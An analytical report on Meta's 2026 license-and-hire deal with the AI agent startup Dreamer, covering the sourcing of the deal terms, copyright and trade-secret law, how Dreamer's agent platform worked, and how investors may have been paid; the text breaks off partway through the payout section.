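# Meta's 2026 deal with the AI startup Dreamer: the hired team, the licensed technology and the investors' return

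## Dreamer, Meta and the forms a deal can take

On March 23, 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, hired the founders and staff of Dreamer, a San Francisco startup whose product let people build AI agents by describing them in ordinary language. Dreamer also gave Meta a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so Dreamer still owns the technology and may license it to others. The startup remained a separate legal entity, and neither side disclosed a price.

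An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task, such as sorting email or planning a trip, with little supervision.

Dreamer wrote on its website that it was licensing its technology to Meta, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Recruits Dreamer Team to Scale Personalized AI Agents*. SiliconANGLE's *Meta acqui-hires the co-founders of agentic AI startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that the licence is non-exclusive. The market-news site Rallies, in *Meta hires Dreamer founders, sees $25M CDS hedge launch*, wrote that Meta had hired the team "without acquiring Dreamer's technology". Strictly, that is compatible with a licence, which transfers no ownership, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that Meta got only the people.

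### From /dev/agents to Dreamer

Dreamer began in late 2024 as /dev/agents. Its founders took the name from /dev/payments, the original name of the payments firm Stripe, as the investment fund CapitalG explained in *Dreamer* (2024).

On November 26, 2024, they announced a $56 million seed round (a startup's first substantial fundraising), led by Index Ventures and CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent Alphabet. The venture firm Conviction and Activant also invested, according to Activant Capital's */dev/agents*. The individual backers included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, who by the time of the Meta deal was running the division that hired the team.

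The valuation is less certain than the sum raised. Bloomberg reported it as $500 million, citing one unnamed source, as PYMNTS noted in *Google Vets Raise $56 Million to Give AI Its 'Android-Like Moment'*. Later articles, including SiliconANGLE's on the Meta deal, repeat the number without that qualification. If the figure is right, the seed investors together got roughly a tenth of the company (11.2% if the $500 million includes their investment, 10.1% if it does not).

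Dreamer's investors backed a plan to do for agents what Android had done for phone apps. CapitalG argued that agents struggle with websites and apps because these are designed for human eyes, and with personal information because it is scattered across devices and services. A single developer could work around these problems for one use, but not for every use. In its view, a shared platform could solve them once for all developers by providing new kinds of interface, a common store of knowledge about the user, and rules for how agents deal with each other and with the outside world.

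In 2024 the intended customers were developers. "As a developer, it's just too hard to build anything good," the chief executive, David Singleton, told Bloomberg at the time. In Latent Space's *Dreamer* (2026), a podcast interview released on March 20, he instead described a product for people with no technical background and said he often had his sister in mind. Engineers still had a role, mostly building the tools that other people's agents would use.

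In January 2026, before the company had announced its product, Singleton showed it to a room of 300 engineers. He introduced the Dreamer name in a February 17 post on his blog, *flurries of latent creativity*, and a beta version with a waiting list opened at about that time. Earlier in the year, the founders had demonstrated the product to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Nat Friedman, one of the leaders of its AI work. The announcement that the team was joining Meta came 34 days after the February post.

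Through most of March, Dreamer acted in public as if it planned to continue. On March 17, in Dreamer's *Community is a product decision* (2026), Singleton invited people to build on the platform and enter a contest, open until April 15, for a $10,000 prize. He added that a few engineers from the January event had since joined the staff. In the Latent Space podcast three days later, he launched a program to pay selected people to build agents alongside his team. Latent Space had recorded that conversation only eleven days before the deal, according to its newsletter, *Dreamer joins Meta Superintelligence Labs*. These activities don't show when the talks with Meta became serious, because a startup in confidential negotiations has good reason to keep publishing as usual.

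### The founders and the staff

Singleton was Stripe's chief technology officer from 2018 to 2024. Before that he was a vice president of engineering at Google, where he founded Android Wear, the version of Android for watches. Dreamer was his first job as a chief executive.

Hugo Barra, the chief product officer, led product management for Android at Google and then built up the international phone business of the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi. In early 2017 he took charge of Oculus, Meta's virtual-reality business, and he stayed until May 2021, according to heise online's *Meta Platforms strengthens AI initiative with return of notable former employees*. Nicholas Jitkoff, the chief design officer, worked on Chrome OS and on Material Design, Google's house style for interfaces, and later held senior design posts at Dropbox and Figma. He also worked at Meta, according to Index Ventures' *The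 Operating System for AI Agents*.

The investors' posts from 2024 name a fourth founder, Ficus Kirkpatrick. He helped create the Danger Hiptop, an early internet phone that T-Mobile sold as the Sidekick, a name Dreamer later gave its central agent. He joined the original Android team before Google bought it, ran engineering for the Google Play store, and then worked with Barra at Meta as a vice president for virtual and augmented reality. He was chief technology officer at /dev/agents, SiliconANGLE reported in *New startup named /dev/agents led by Ex-Google, Meta tech leaders raises $56M* (2024).

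Kirkpatrick had probably left by early 2026, though this is an inference from omissions. Singleton's February post credits "Hugo, Nicholas and others". In the podcast he called Barra "my co-founder" and Jitkoff "our other co-founder", which suggests there were only three founders. SiliconANGLE also counted three in its coverage of the deal. CapitalG's post lists Kirkpatrick beside the new company name, but it is dated 2024 and looks like an old text with the name updated. None of these accounts mentions a departure or a reason for one.

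The best figure for the size of the staff comes from Singleton, who told Latent Space, "We're about 17 people at the company now." He credited the product he had just demonstrated to a core team of about six, and said everyone worked as an individual contributor, though many had been managers before. He had no motive to round the number up, because he was arguing in the interview for small teams, saying that each extra person makes it harder to keep everyone informed. Aerolab, a design studio that built seven of the first Dreamer apps, wrote in *Designing what infinite possibilities look like* that the entire team went to Meta. If so, Meta gained about 17 people.

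### Meta Superintelligence Labs

The division they joined, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was about nine months old. Meta set it up in June 2025, after critics panned Llama 4, the AI model it had released that April. Also in June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Wang, as its first chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Wang's division took in Meta's model builders, AI product teams and long-standing research group, FAIR. He and Zuckerberg then tried to recruit researchers from rival laboratories, reportedly with pay packages that reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

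The product Meta had in mind partly explains why a division built around model researchers would want a team that had never trained a large model. In a 2025 manifesto, Zuckerberg argued that the most meaningful effect of AI would come from everyone having a "personal superintelligence" that knows them and helps with their own goals. In an internal post telling employees about the Dreamer hires, which Bloomberg reviewed for *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026), Wang described agents that would be "truly personalized and always-on" and would work across Meta's services and wearable devices. Dreamer had just released something close to this to the public, though on a tiny scale.

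Meta was also behind in this area. When it released its Muse Spark model on April 8, two weeks after the deal, it said in its technical post that the model was still weak at coding and at long tasks carried out by agents. Dreamer's system depended on both abilities, since users who could not program relied on its central agent to write and test the code for the agents they wanted.

Meta has since launched a personal agent, in September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026), and released models built to run such agents, in October (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026). Zuckerberg said in an October interview on Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents" (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). This makes it easier to see why Meta wanted people who build agents, but the launches don't show how much the Dreamer team contributed.

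### Four ways to get a startup's people or technology

A large firm that wants a startup's team or technology can buy the company, buy its assets, hire its staff, or hire the staff and license the technology. These deals differ in who owns the technology afterwards and who gets the money, but they can look alike from outside because in each case the team may join the larger firm the following week. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the larger firm will spend $100 million in all and the startup owes its creditors $10 million.

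To buy the company, the firm buys its shares. The startup becomes a subsidiary that the firm controls, and it keeps its code, patents, contracts and debts. The founders, the investors and any employees with stock receive the money. In the invented case they would get about $90 million in total, because the buyer would lower its price to account for the $10 million of debt it takes on. Most people picture this kind of deal when they read that one company has acquired another. One example is Manus, an agent startup whose purchase Meta announced in December 2025.

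In an asset purchase, the startup sells particular assets, typically its code, patents and brand, and its shareholders keep their shares. The buyer owns those assets outright, while the startup usually keeps its debts unless the buyer agrees to take them on. Here the $100 million goes to the startup itself, which has to pay tax, its creditors and its costs before its shareholders receive anything. The amount left for them is the distributable proceeds. Under American law, at least, the staff do not transfer with the assets, so a buyer that wants them has to offer them jobs.

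Hiring only the staff is simpler on paper but much harsher on the investors. The larger firm spends its $100 million on salaries, signing bonuses and stock for the people it hires, and the startup gets nothing. The startup still owns its technology, but it has lost the people who understood it, and it still owes the $10 million. The new employees bring their skill and general experience, but they are not allowed to bring the code or the trade secrets. Founders who sit on the board also owe duties to the company, and investors may well sue if those founders leave with its staff in return for pay packages elsewhere.

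A license-and-hire deal avoids much of that by making two payments. The larger firm pays the staff to join, and it pays the startup a fee to use its technology, which the startup still owns. If the firm in the invented case splits its budget into $30 million for the staff and $70 million for the licence, the startup can pay its debts, tax and costs from the licence fee and pass the rest to its shareholders. This gives the investors a reason to consent.

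Every dollar moved from the licensing fee to the pay packages goes to the people changing jobs instead of the shareholders, so the two groups' interests conflict. Founders who change jobs belong to both groups, because they own shares and are also negotiating their own pay. An investor gains only from the fee, and so would a founder who had left earlier and kept his stock.

The Dreamer deal belongs to this last type. Latent Space called it an "execuhire", its own word for deals that combine licensing and hiring without an acquisition. SiliconANGLE called it an acqui-hire, which covers any deal made mainly to hire a company's staff, whatever its legal form. Both labels can apply. The Decoder reported the licence but wrote that Meta was "almost certainly after the talent more than anything else".

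The reported payout, like the licence, suggests that Meta did more than hire Dreamer's staff. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that Dreamer's backers would get more than they had invested. Hiring alone would have left them with a company with no employees and whatever remained of the $56 million.

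## What the parties agreed and how it is known

The person who told Bloomberg about the payout also said that Dreamer would remain a separate legal entity and that Meta's licence was non-exclusive. Bloomberg described this source only as someone familiar with the matter, so readers can't tell whether the details came from Meta, Dreamer or an investor. The other known terms come from named sources. Alexandr Wang told Meta's employees about the hires, and Dreamer announced both the hires and the licence on its website.

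| Term | Who stated it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer's founders and staff join Meta Superintelligence Labs | Wang, in an internal post; Dreamer, in a letter on its website; the founders, in public posts | Strong: people on both sides confirmed it |
| Meta gets a licence to Dreamer's technology | Dreamer, in its letter; Singleton, in a public post; the unnamed person | Strong, though only Dreamer confirmed it by name |
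| The licence is non-exclusive | The unnamed person | One source |
| Dreamer remains a separate legal entity | The unnamed person | One source, but the licence makes it very likely |
| Backers get back more than they invested | The unnamed person | One source, with nothing independent to support it |
| The price | Nobody | Neither side disclosed it when the deal became public |

### What Meta confirmed

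Wang wrote his internal post on the morning of Monday, March 23. He told employees that Singleton, Barra and Jitkoff were all joining, according to Bloomberg's full story, which also ran in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Meta hires Dreamer’s founders in latest bet*.

Wang is a very good source on the hiring, because he runs the division the team was joining and was writing to people who would soon work with them. He also welcomed the team publicly in a comment under Singleton's announcement, heise online reported. His enthusiasm is weaker evidence of the team's quality, since he had invested his own money in Dreamer in 2024.

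There is slightly more doubt about whether every employee joined Meta. The Decoder's *Meta acqui-hires Dreamer's entire team to bolster its lagging AI agent ambitions* makes that claim in its headline, and the design studio Aerolab wrote the same. But the coverage names only the three founders, so outsiders might well not have heard if one or two of the roughly 17 people had turned Meta down.

Meta's press office gave no information about the terms. A spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the company did not immediately reply to PYMNTS. Two weeks earlier, when the founders of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, joined the same division, a spokesperson had given TechCrunch a statement about what they would bring. Wang confirmed the Dreamer hiring for Meta, but the licence was announced by Dreamer.

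### Dreamer's letter as evidence of the licence

Dreamer was describing its own contract in the letter that PYMNTS summarised, and it had good reason to be accurate. Meta and Dreamer's investors were both likely to read the letter, and a false statement about who may use the company's main asset could have caused trouble with either. Dreamer also had no obvious reason to invent a licence.

The letter is less trustworthy about the product's success. The team wrote that thousands of people had used the beta in its first month and built thousands of agents, for jobs such as managing email and working toward health goals. Outsiders could not check these round numbers, and the letter was meant to show the company at its best.

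Singleton also announced the deal on X and LinkedIn. Heise online, relying on the X post, reported that the employees were moving to Meta as part of a licensing agreement. This report is probably not independent confirmation. Dreamer seems to have drafted one announcement and adapted it for each site, so the letter and the posts amount to a single statement by one party. In the letter, the team wrote that they and Meta's leaders "see the same future", and on LinkedIn, Singleton wrote that they "shared the same vision of the future". Both sentences continue with identical words about billions of people creating software.

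Heise online's account adds that the hiring and the licence were arranged together. Bloomberg's later text supports this, since it describes the licence as part of the deal. Heise online's exact wording is weak evidence, though, because it translated its article from German.

PYMNTS did not cite the letter on money or on whether Dreamer could license the technology to others. The only source for those points is the unnamed person cited by Bloomberg.

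### Three terms from one unnamed person

The claim that Dreamer remains a separate legal entity depends least on this source, because the licence nearly implies it. Somebody has to own the technology to license it, and a licence would hardly have been worth announcing if Meta had bought the whole company. Dreamer was therefore almost certainly still a separate company on March 23, but nothing the person told Bloomberg was a commitment that it would remain one for long.

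Whether the licence is non-exclusive matters more, because an exclusive licence can shut out everyone else, sometimes including the owner, which makes it close to a purchase. The letter is good evidence that a licence exists, but PYMNTS's summary of it gives no evidence of whether that licence is exclusive. Latent Space's "execuhire" label would fit either kind. The claim that the licence is non-exclusive is plausible and nobody has contradicted it, but it comes from one person.

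The claim that Dreamer's investors made a profit has the weakest support. Almost anyone involved could have had a reason to spread it. Founders may want to raise money again, investors like to report gains, and Meta benefits if other startups' investors expect to profit from a deal with it. The claim may still be true, but these motives are a reason to want a second source.

Bloomberg interviewed Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of the security firm Palo Alto Networks and an early backer of Dreamer, on the day of the deal. He could have been a source on the investors' return, but the remark Bloomberg printed was about how hard it is to run an AI startup on "shifting sands", not his return. The claim that investors got back more than they put in is also imprecise. If the backers had put in only the $56 million seed round, the claim would be true of a payout of either $57 million or $400 million.

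The letter makes the unnamed person somewhat more believable overall. This person knew about the licence, which Dreamer confirmed under its own name, so they probably knew something about the rest of the contract. But earlier the same day, Bloomberg had relied on "a person familiar with the matter" for a statement that suggested the opposite.

### The early report that Meta took no technology

Stocktwits, a site for small investors, has a record of that earlier statement. At 4:09 p.m. Eastern time on March 23, *Meta Hires Ex-Google, Ex-Stripe Dreamer Team Sans Tech For Superintelligence Push* (Suresh, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the deal did not include Dreamer's technology.

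Bloomberg then revised its story. One version is timed at 7:03 p.m. Eastern and has a "(3)" after the headline, which is how Bloomberg usually marks a third update. By 8:02 p.m., SiliconANGLE was reporting the non-exclusive licence, based on Bloomberg's story. The published account of what Meta received had changed in less than four hours. The text that The Star printed omits the earlier line about excluded technology, with no note explaining why.

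Some sites kept the first account. The Technology Express' *Meta Recruits Dreamer AI Team For Its New Superintelligence Labs*, which is undated, describes a deal for talent only and adds that Dreamer's tools "were not included in the deal". Suresh had attributed this claim to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. The Technology Express gave no source, so it presented an anonymous and already outdated claim as fact. The similar line on Rallies may have the same origin. Both sites' writers probably summarised an early version of the story and didn't go back when the original changed.

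Outlets dropped the attribution from the later account in much the same way. SiliconANGLE attributed the payout claim to one person but presented the licence and the separate entity as terms of the deal without attribution, and a photo caption in The Star did the same. Gizchina's *Meta Hires Dreamer AI Team* (2026) listed among its key points that the investors had "reportedly" made a profit. It also put Dreamer's founding in 2026, more than a year too late. Heise online first called the deal an acquisition, then said further down that it was apparently not a complete takeover.

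The early and later reports can both be right if the unnamed person meant only that Meta was not buying the technology, since a licence leaves the ownership with Dreamer. Gizchina's wording is close to this reading, as it says Meta gets access through a licence "instead of fully absorbing" the technology. This is an inference, and Bloomberg has not explained the change in the text that The Star printed.

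The editors dropped the first statement when they could have kept it and added a sentence about the licence. This suggests that they had come to see it as wrong, or at least misleading, rather than just incomplete. Perhaps the source had been mistaken, or had been talking only about the employment offers. Bloomberg may also have found a second person who knew more. If the same person gave both accounts, the payout claim deserves a little more caution, because that person would already have got one important term wrong or described it badly.

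The deal itself is much less likely to have changed during the afternoon. Wang had told employees about the hires that morning, and companies normally settle who may use a technology before they announce that the people who built it are leaving.

Whichever explanation is correct, Dreamer's letter is enough to show that descriptions of the deal as team-only are wrong.

### What the announcements left out

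A deal of this kind usually involves a licence between the two companies, an employment agreement for each person who moves, and often a promise by the startup not to sue the people who leave. The March coverage includes none of these contracts and leaves out most of the terms they must contain.

- **The fee.** The coverage has no figure for the licence, for the deal as a whole, or even for a range. Meta had little reason to volunteer one. American securities rules require listed companies to disclose promptly certain agreements that are material to them, and this one was probably far too small. Suresh noted that Meta planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. A fee equal to Dreamer's entire reported valuation of $500 million would have been less than half a percent of that.

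- **The scope and duration of the licence.** Reporters wrote only of Dreamer's "technology". That could mean the whole platform or just parts of it, such as Sidekick, the central agent. The coverage also leaves open whether Meta may use it for a few years or permanently, and whether it may alter the code and build on it.

- **The pay packages.** Salaries, signing bonuses and stock grants are all unknown, as is whether the founders had to stay at Meta for some time to collect everything they were due. The nine-figure packages that Meta reportedly offered some researchers from rival laboratories are a poor guide, because nothing in the coverage connects such sums to Dreamer. Without both the pay and the fee, outsiders can't work out how Meta divided its money between the people it hired and the shareholders.

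- **Any duty on Dreamer to keep operating.** It takes very little to remain a legal entity: a registration, a director and someone to file the paperwork. Neither PYMNTS's summary of the letter nor Bloomberg's story includes an obligation to run the product, hire new staff or look for other licensees. The team wrote that it would carry on its mission "at Meta Superintelligence Labs", which suggests that the founders no longer saw the company they were leaving as the place for that work.

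- **The date of the agreement.** Latent Space wrote that Meta's purchase of Manus was "also done in a matter of 10 days", which implies that the Dreamer deal was about as quick. But the only date behind this seems to be that of its own interview with the founders, eleven days before the announcement. Singleton had shown Zuckerberg the product earlier in the year, so the talks could have been going on for much longer.

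- **Wang's part in the negotiations.** If the payout went to every backer, Wang made money from a deal that benefited his own division. The coverage doesn't reveal whether he helped to set the terms or left that to others at Meta.

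## What the technology licence gave Meta

The product itself is the best guide to what Meta could have licensed, and Singleton explained how it worked to an audience of engineers in his March interview with Latent Space. He was promoting it and gave few measurements, so his claims about how well it worked need some caution. He is a better source on how the parts fitted together, because he showed the interviewer the code, prompts and logs as he talked.

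### Tools, agents and Sidekick

The bottom layer consisted of tools, Dreamer's name for connections to outside data and services such as Google search and Gmail. When early testers wanted sports apps, Dreamer's staff connected live data feeds for Formula One, baseball and American football instead of collecting scores from web pages. Outside programmers could also add tools. Dreamer reviewed each one before releasing it and paid its maker according to how much agents used it.

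Dreamer ran its own tools for common jobs such as translating text, generating images and finding recipes. An agent could request a translation without specifying an AI model. Dreamer kept the request format fixed and could swap in a better model later, so an agent built in March should still work a year later.

Users' agents sat on top of the tools. Each agent was a small application that Dreamer hosted, with a few standard parts:

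- a trigger that started it, such as the arrival of an email matching a filter
- code that set out the steps, by default in the programming language TypeScript
- prompts for the steps that needed an AI model's judgement
- a database for anything the agent had to keep between runs
- an interface on the web and on the user's phone.

Singleton had built an app to plan his schedule at a conference. It used the published program and the subjects he said interested him, and ran a separate prompt for each time slot to choose a talk. It produced a full schedule in 30 or 40 seconds. He said building the app took him about 25 minutes, between meetings.

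An agent could start a sub-agent for jobs too open-ended for fixed steps, such as finding out who a stranger is before a meeting. The sub-agent worked more freely and had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from others on the same hardware). It could use the platform's tools and search the public web.

Sidekick, the central agent, built the other agents. It looked at the tools and agents a user already had, drew up a plan, wrote the code and tested the result. A first build often took 10 to 15 minutes. Singleton admitted this was slower than on some other platforms, but said it worked most of the time. If Dreamer had no tool for something the agent needed, Sidekick told the user.

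Agents also had to go through Sidekick to call one another, and it checked each request against what the user had allowed. Singleton compared this to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that decides which applications may use which files and devices. The comparison may be too generous, because a kernel applies fixed rules, while Sidekick relied at least partly on a language model, which hostile text in an email or web page can mislead. Singleton did not explain how much of the checking was ordinary code. That matters a lot in a system that could read people's email and, through one outside tool, their bank records.

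Sidekick's memory of the user seems to have been less distinctive. In an early version, Dreamer's engineers stored facts about the user in a database that retrieved them by similarity of meaning. This worked but was more complicated than necessary, so they replaced it. Singleton told Latent Space that the new system was "pretty similar to what you'll find in lots of other products", though more than one employee was still working on it.

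Engineers would probably have valued the developer kit most. It was a set of code libraries with a command-line program for building and managing agents, and Dreamer built it before anything else. Sidekick used the same program when it wrote code, so Dreamer's staff had to document it well enough for an AI to follow. Human programmers could also download an agent's code, edit it with an outside coding tool such as Cursor or Claude Code, and send it back.

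Dreamer used AI models from other companies. Singleton's conference app used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and he said Dreamer kept testing alternatives, including larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dreamer built much of its own infrastructure early on, then turned to outside providers so its engineers could concentrate on what was new. It still wrote the software that managed each agent's database.

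Dreamer could license only what it owned or had the right to pass on. This excluded the outside models and probably the sports feeds, whose suppliers would have had their own terms. It may also have excluded many of the tools and agents in the public gallery, because users and outside firms had made them. That left Meta mainly with Sidekick, the developer kit, the hosting and permission software, and the tools that Dreamer had written itself.

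### One request, from recipe to grocery list

Cooking is an example of how these parts worked together. Dreamer added a recipes tool because so many early testers wanted help with cooking, and the platform also had a tool for the grocery-delivery service Instacart. The request below is invented but follows Singleton's description of the system.

Suppose a user has an agent that keeps the family's grocery list. She asks Sidekick for a second one that suggests three dinners every Sunday and adds the ingredients to the list.

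1. Sidekick looks through the available tools and her existing agents. It finds the recipes tool and the grocery agent and plans to use both.
2. It writes the code and prompts for the dinner agent, runs it, and fixes the errors that turn up. She can read the code if she wants to, but she doesn't have to.
3. Dreamer hosts the finished agent and creates a database for it, where the agent can record the dinners it has already suggested.
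4. On Sunday the agent starts. It uses what Sidekick remembers about the family (perhaps one of the children won't eat fish), gets some candidates from the recipes tool, and has an AI model choose three.
5. The ingredients have to go on a list that belongs to the grocery agent, so the dinner agent asks Sidekick. Sidekick checks that the user has allowed this and then runs the grocery agent's function for adding items.
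6. The new items show up on her phone. If she has also given the grocery agent permission to use Instacart, it can take the order from there.

Many products could have built a standalone dinner agent in early 2026. The fifth step is harder to find elsewhere because the two agents need a common way to describe what they can do, and a way to decide whether they may do it. When Dreamer built an agent, Sidekick handled the description by dividing the code into functions and marking those that the rest of the system could call.

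Singleton gave one real example of this kind, which a user had told Dreamer's staff about on the morning of the interview. The user had built a to-do list that tried to complete its own items, and had just connected it to Granola, an app that takes notes in meetings. When he promised in a meeting to introduce a job candidate to someone, the promise appeared on the list, and the to-do agent got his recruiting agent to make the introduction. This example, retold by the company's chief executive, shows that the mechanism could work outside a demonstration, but not how often it did.

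### Why hiring the engineers was not enough

The people who moved to Meta had written this system, but they almost certainly did not own it. The Copyright Office's circular *Works Made for Hire* explains that American copyright law treats an employer as the author of work its employees create as part of their jobs. The statute, reproduced in the Office's *Chapter 2*, gives the employer all the rights unless both sides have signed a document that says otherwise.

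This applies to founders too, once they are employees. Singleton, Barra and Jitkoff owned shares in the company, and the company owned the code. They would at first have owned anything they wrote before the company existed, but the seed investors would normally have required them to sign it over.

The same chapter also separates ownership of a copyright from ownership of any object that contains the work, so an engineer who arrived at Meta with all of Dreamer's code on a laptop would not have given Meta any right to use it.

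Copyright protects code but not the ideas behind it, so even without a licence, Meta's new employees could have designed another go-between for agents and written it from scratch. But they knew the original code well, and wherever the new code resembled it, Dreamer or a later owner of its copyright could have argued that the engineers had copied from memory. Firms that want to reproduce a competitor's software often avoid this accusation by using programmers who have never seen it, which Meta could not do with the Dreamer team. Hiring the whole team therefore made a licence more useful to Meta.

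Trade-secret law adds another restriction. California law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act both protect information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, even when no one has copied any code. Dreamer's trade secrets might have included unreleased designs or its detailed test results for different AI models.

Some knowledge is hard to classify as either a company's secret or an employee's general skill. According to Singleton, Dreamer's engineers had tried most of the published methods for giving agents a memory and had learned that a simpler system was good enough. An engineer can take that sort of judgement to any later job, and Singleton had told the public about it anyway. But the measurements behind it may well have been Dreamer's property, and an engineer who rejects a design in a new job can't always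 tell whether she is relying on the measurements or on her general judgement.

California, where Dreamer was based, gives unusually strong protection to people who change jobs. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) shows that state law voids, with limited exceptions, "every contract by which anyone is restrained" from a lawful profession, trade or business. *California Extends Prohibition on Noncompete Agreements* (2024), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), traces the rule to an 1872 statute, which the legislature strengthened from January 2024. The current wording, in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), covers non-compete clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored". An ordinary non-compete clause therefore could not have stopped Dreamer's engineers from working for Meta.

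But the ban concerns only where people may work, so it gives the new employer no right to the old employer's property. Uber hired an engineer from Google's self-driving car project, and in 2017 Waymo, which grew out of that project, sued Uber, alleging that he had taken thousands of confidential files. Uber settled the next year for stock worth about $245 million.

Even after a startup loses its entire staff, its shareholders could press the board to sue, or the company could sell its rights to someone more willing to go to court. A licence covering both the code and the know-how would remove most of that risk. Meta's new engineers could then reuse an old design without first checking where the idea came from.

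### What "non-exclusive" leaves with Dreamer

Meta reportedly received a non-exclusive licence, which American copyright law does not count as a transfer of ownership. The law's definition of such a transfer, reproduced in Civic Source's *section 101*, includes exclusive licences but expressly excludes non-exclusive ones.

An exclusive licence counts as a transfer because the owner can divide a copyright and hand over one piece of it. The official notes on GovInfo give the example of a local broadcaster with the exclusive right to transmit a work in its area. The broadcaster owns that right and has the legal protection that comes with it, although someone else owns the rest of the copyright. Dreamer could have given Meta something similar, such as the exclusive right to use its code in consumer apps for five years. Dreamer could not then have licensed the code to Google for the same purpose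 in that period, but it might still have licensed it to a bank for internal use.

Outright assignment goes further. Had Dreamer assigned the whole copyright to Meta, it would have needed Meta's permission even to run its own product.

| | Non-exclusive licence | Exclusive licence | Assignment of the whole copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copyright | Dreamer | Meta owns the right it licensed; Dreamer owns the rest | Meta |
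| Can Dreamer license the code to others? | Yes | Only outside the area it gave to Meta | No |
| Can Meta sue someone who copies the code? | Normally no | Yes, within its area | Yes |
| Does the law require a signed document? | No | Yes | Yes |

Rights held under an exclusive licence may also be harder to transfer than rights acquired by assignment. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that an exclusive licensee needs the copyright owner's consent to transfer its licence. Many copyright scholars think that decision was wrong.

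The IT Law Wiki notes that a non-exclusive licence does not have to be in writing, but Meta had a strong reason to want a signed one. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's text, a non-exclusive licence that the owner has signed takes priority over a later transfer of ownership. If Dreamer's shareholders later sold the copyright to one of Meta's competitors, Meta could therefore keep using the code under the terms it had already agreed.

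On paper, Dreamer could still offer the same technology to Google, OpenAI or anyone else, unless another part of its agreement with Meta forbade it.

In practice the right is probably worth much less. A company licensing a platform like this would normally expect help with installation, security fixes, and support when a change to an outside service breaks a tool. The people who could have provided this now worked for Meta. A new licensee would also have needed its own contracts for the AI models and data feeds. And the software would become outdated quickly, because it had to keep up with models and services that changed every few months.

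The code may have been easier to take over than most abandoned software, though. Dreamer had documented its developer kit for AI coding agents, and Singleton said that the company had applied the same ideas to its own code. The company used TypeScript throughout, which catches many mistakes before a program runs, so an agent can use the errors to fix its code. A buyer with good coding agents could perhaps have got the system running without any of the people who wrote it. But the purchase would still have been risky, and the buyer's own engineers could have built a similar product and been around to maintain it.

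Meta may not have needed an exclusive licence to keep competitors away from Dreamer's technology, because hiring the staff had already made the technology much less attractive to anyone else.

### How much the code itself was worth

Meta may have licensed the technology because it wanted the software. Dreamer had a working product when Meta was behind in agents, and the team could have continued from its existing code instead of spending months rebuilding it. Dreamer had also kept its tools independent of any particular AI model, so Meta could in principle have replaced the Anthropic and OpenAI models with its own without rewriting every agent.

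The other reading is that the licence mainly protected Meta from lawsuits and gave it a legitimate way to pay Dreamer's shareholders. The Decoder leaned towards this reading and also suggested that the deal was structured to avoid antitrust scrutiny. That would be another reason for Meta to license the technology even if it had little use for it.

A rough estimate of the cost of rebuilding the software helps to compare the two. The company was about 15 months old when its beta opened, so the core team of about six had put in about 7.5 person-years of work. Counting all 17 employees for the whole period gives about 21 person-years, which is certainly too high because the staff grew over time. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, a deliberately generous assumption, rebuilding would cost between $7.5 million and $21 million. The same people would probably be faster the second time, since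 they would know which approaches had failed.

A licence fee in that range could simply be payment for software. A fee of $100 million would be harder to explain by the code alone, though a firm spending as much on AI as Meta might pay that much to reach the market a few months earlier. But Meta would have had to believe that Dreamer's existing code would save those months. Dreamer ran on other companies' models and infrastructure for a fairly small number of users, and much of it would have needed rework before it could serve Meta's billions of users.

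The second reading fits the available evidence better. Singleton himself described the memory system as ordinary, and Meta had its own models and data centres. If the unnamed source is right, Meta also accepted terms that left Dreamer free to license the same technology to competitors, which would be odd if Meta saw the code as an important advantage. But Meta may have avoided exclusivity for regulatory reasons, or because it had already hired everyone who could support another customer.

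Meta could still reuse some of the software, most likely the developer kit and the system that let agents call each other through Sidekick, because these were specific to Dreamer and depended least on outside suppliers. The two readings of the licence, as legal protection and as access to useful code, also overlap. Legal protection is most valuable when engineers intend to build something close to what they built before, and they would probably then want to consult the old code too.

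The contract would largely settle whether Meta wanted working software or legal protection. If it wanted software, the contract should require Dreamer to deliver its source code and documentation, and should let Meta modify them. A short grant of rights attached to a broad promise not to sue would suggest legal protection. Dreamer's accounts could also help, especially if they showed how the parties set the fee. Valuing the software first would suggest that Meta wanted the software, while calculating the fee from what the investors were due would suggest that it wanted legal protection. If a second customer paid a similar price, that would be good evidence that the code had value without the people who wrote it.

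Meta's later products are harder to use as evidence. Its Muse agent does some of the things Dreamer did, but the same designers might well have built a similar product without reusing any code.

An unusual design choice found in both companies' software would be stronger evidence that Meta used Dreamer's code. Dreamer stored the successive versions of each agent in its own system, although almost all programmers use a free program called Git for this. Singleton said that the homemade system had been the quickest way to let Sidekick handle versions, and that if the team started over, "we might make this git". Engineers rebuilding the platform from scratch would have little reason to repeat that choice, so finding the same version system inside Meta's agent software would suggest that the code had moved along with the people.

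## How the investors and staff were paid

Neither Meta nor Dreamer has explained how the payments worked. Bloomberg's unnamed source said only that Dreamer's investors would get back more than they had put in. But most American venture investors use similar contracts, which limit the ways this could be true and who would have had to give something up.

### From Meta's fee to the shareholders

In a license-and-hire deal, the startup adds the fee to any cash left from earlier fundraising. It owes tax on the fee, at a federal rate of 21%, although it can usually deduct some of its past losses. After the startup pays its taxes, debts and costs, its board chooses how to distribute the remaining money to shareholders.

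A dividend is the simplest way to pass a licence fee to shareholders, because it pays out on every share and leaves ownership unchanged. In Google's 2025 deal with the coding startup Windsurf, shareholders received the licence fee as a dividend, according to Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*.

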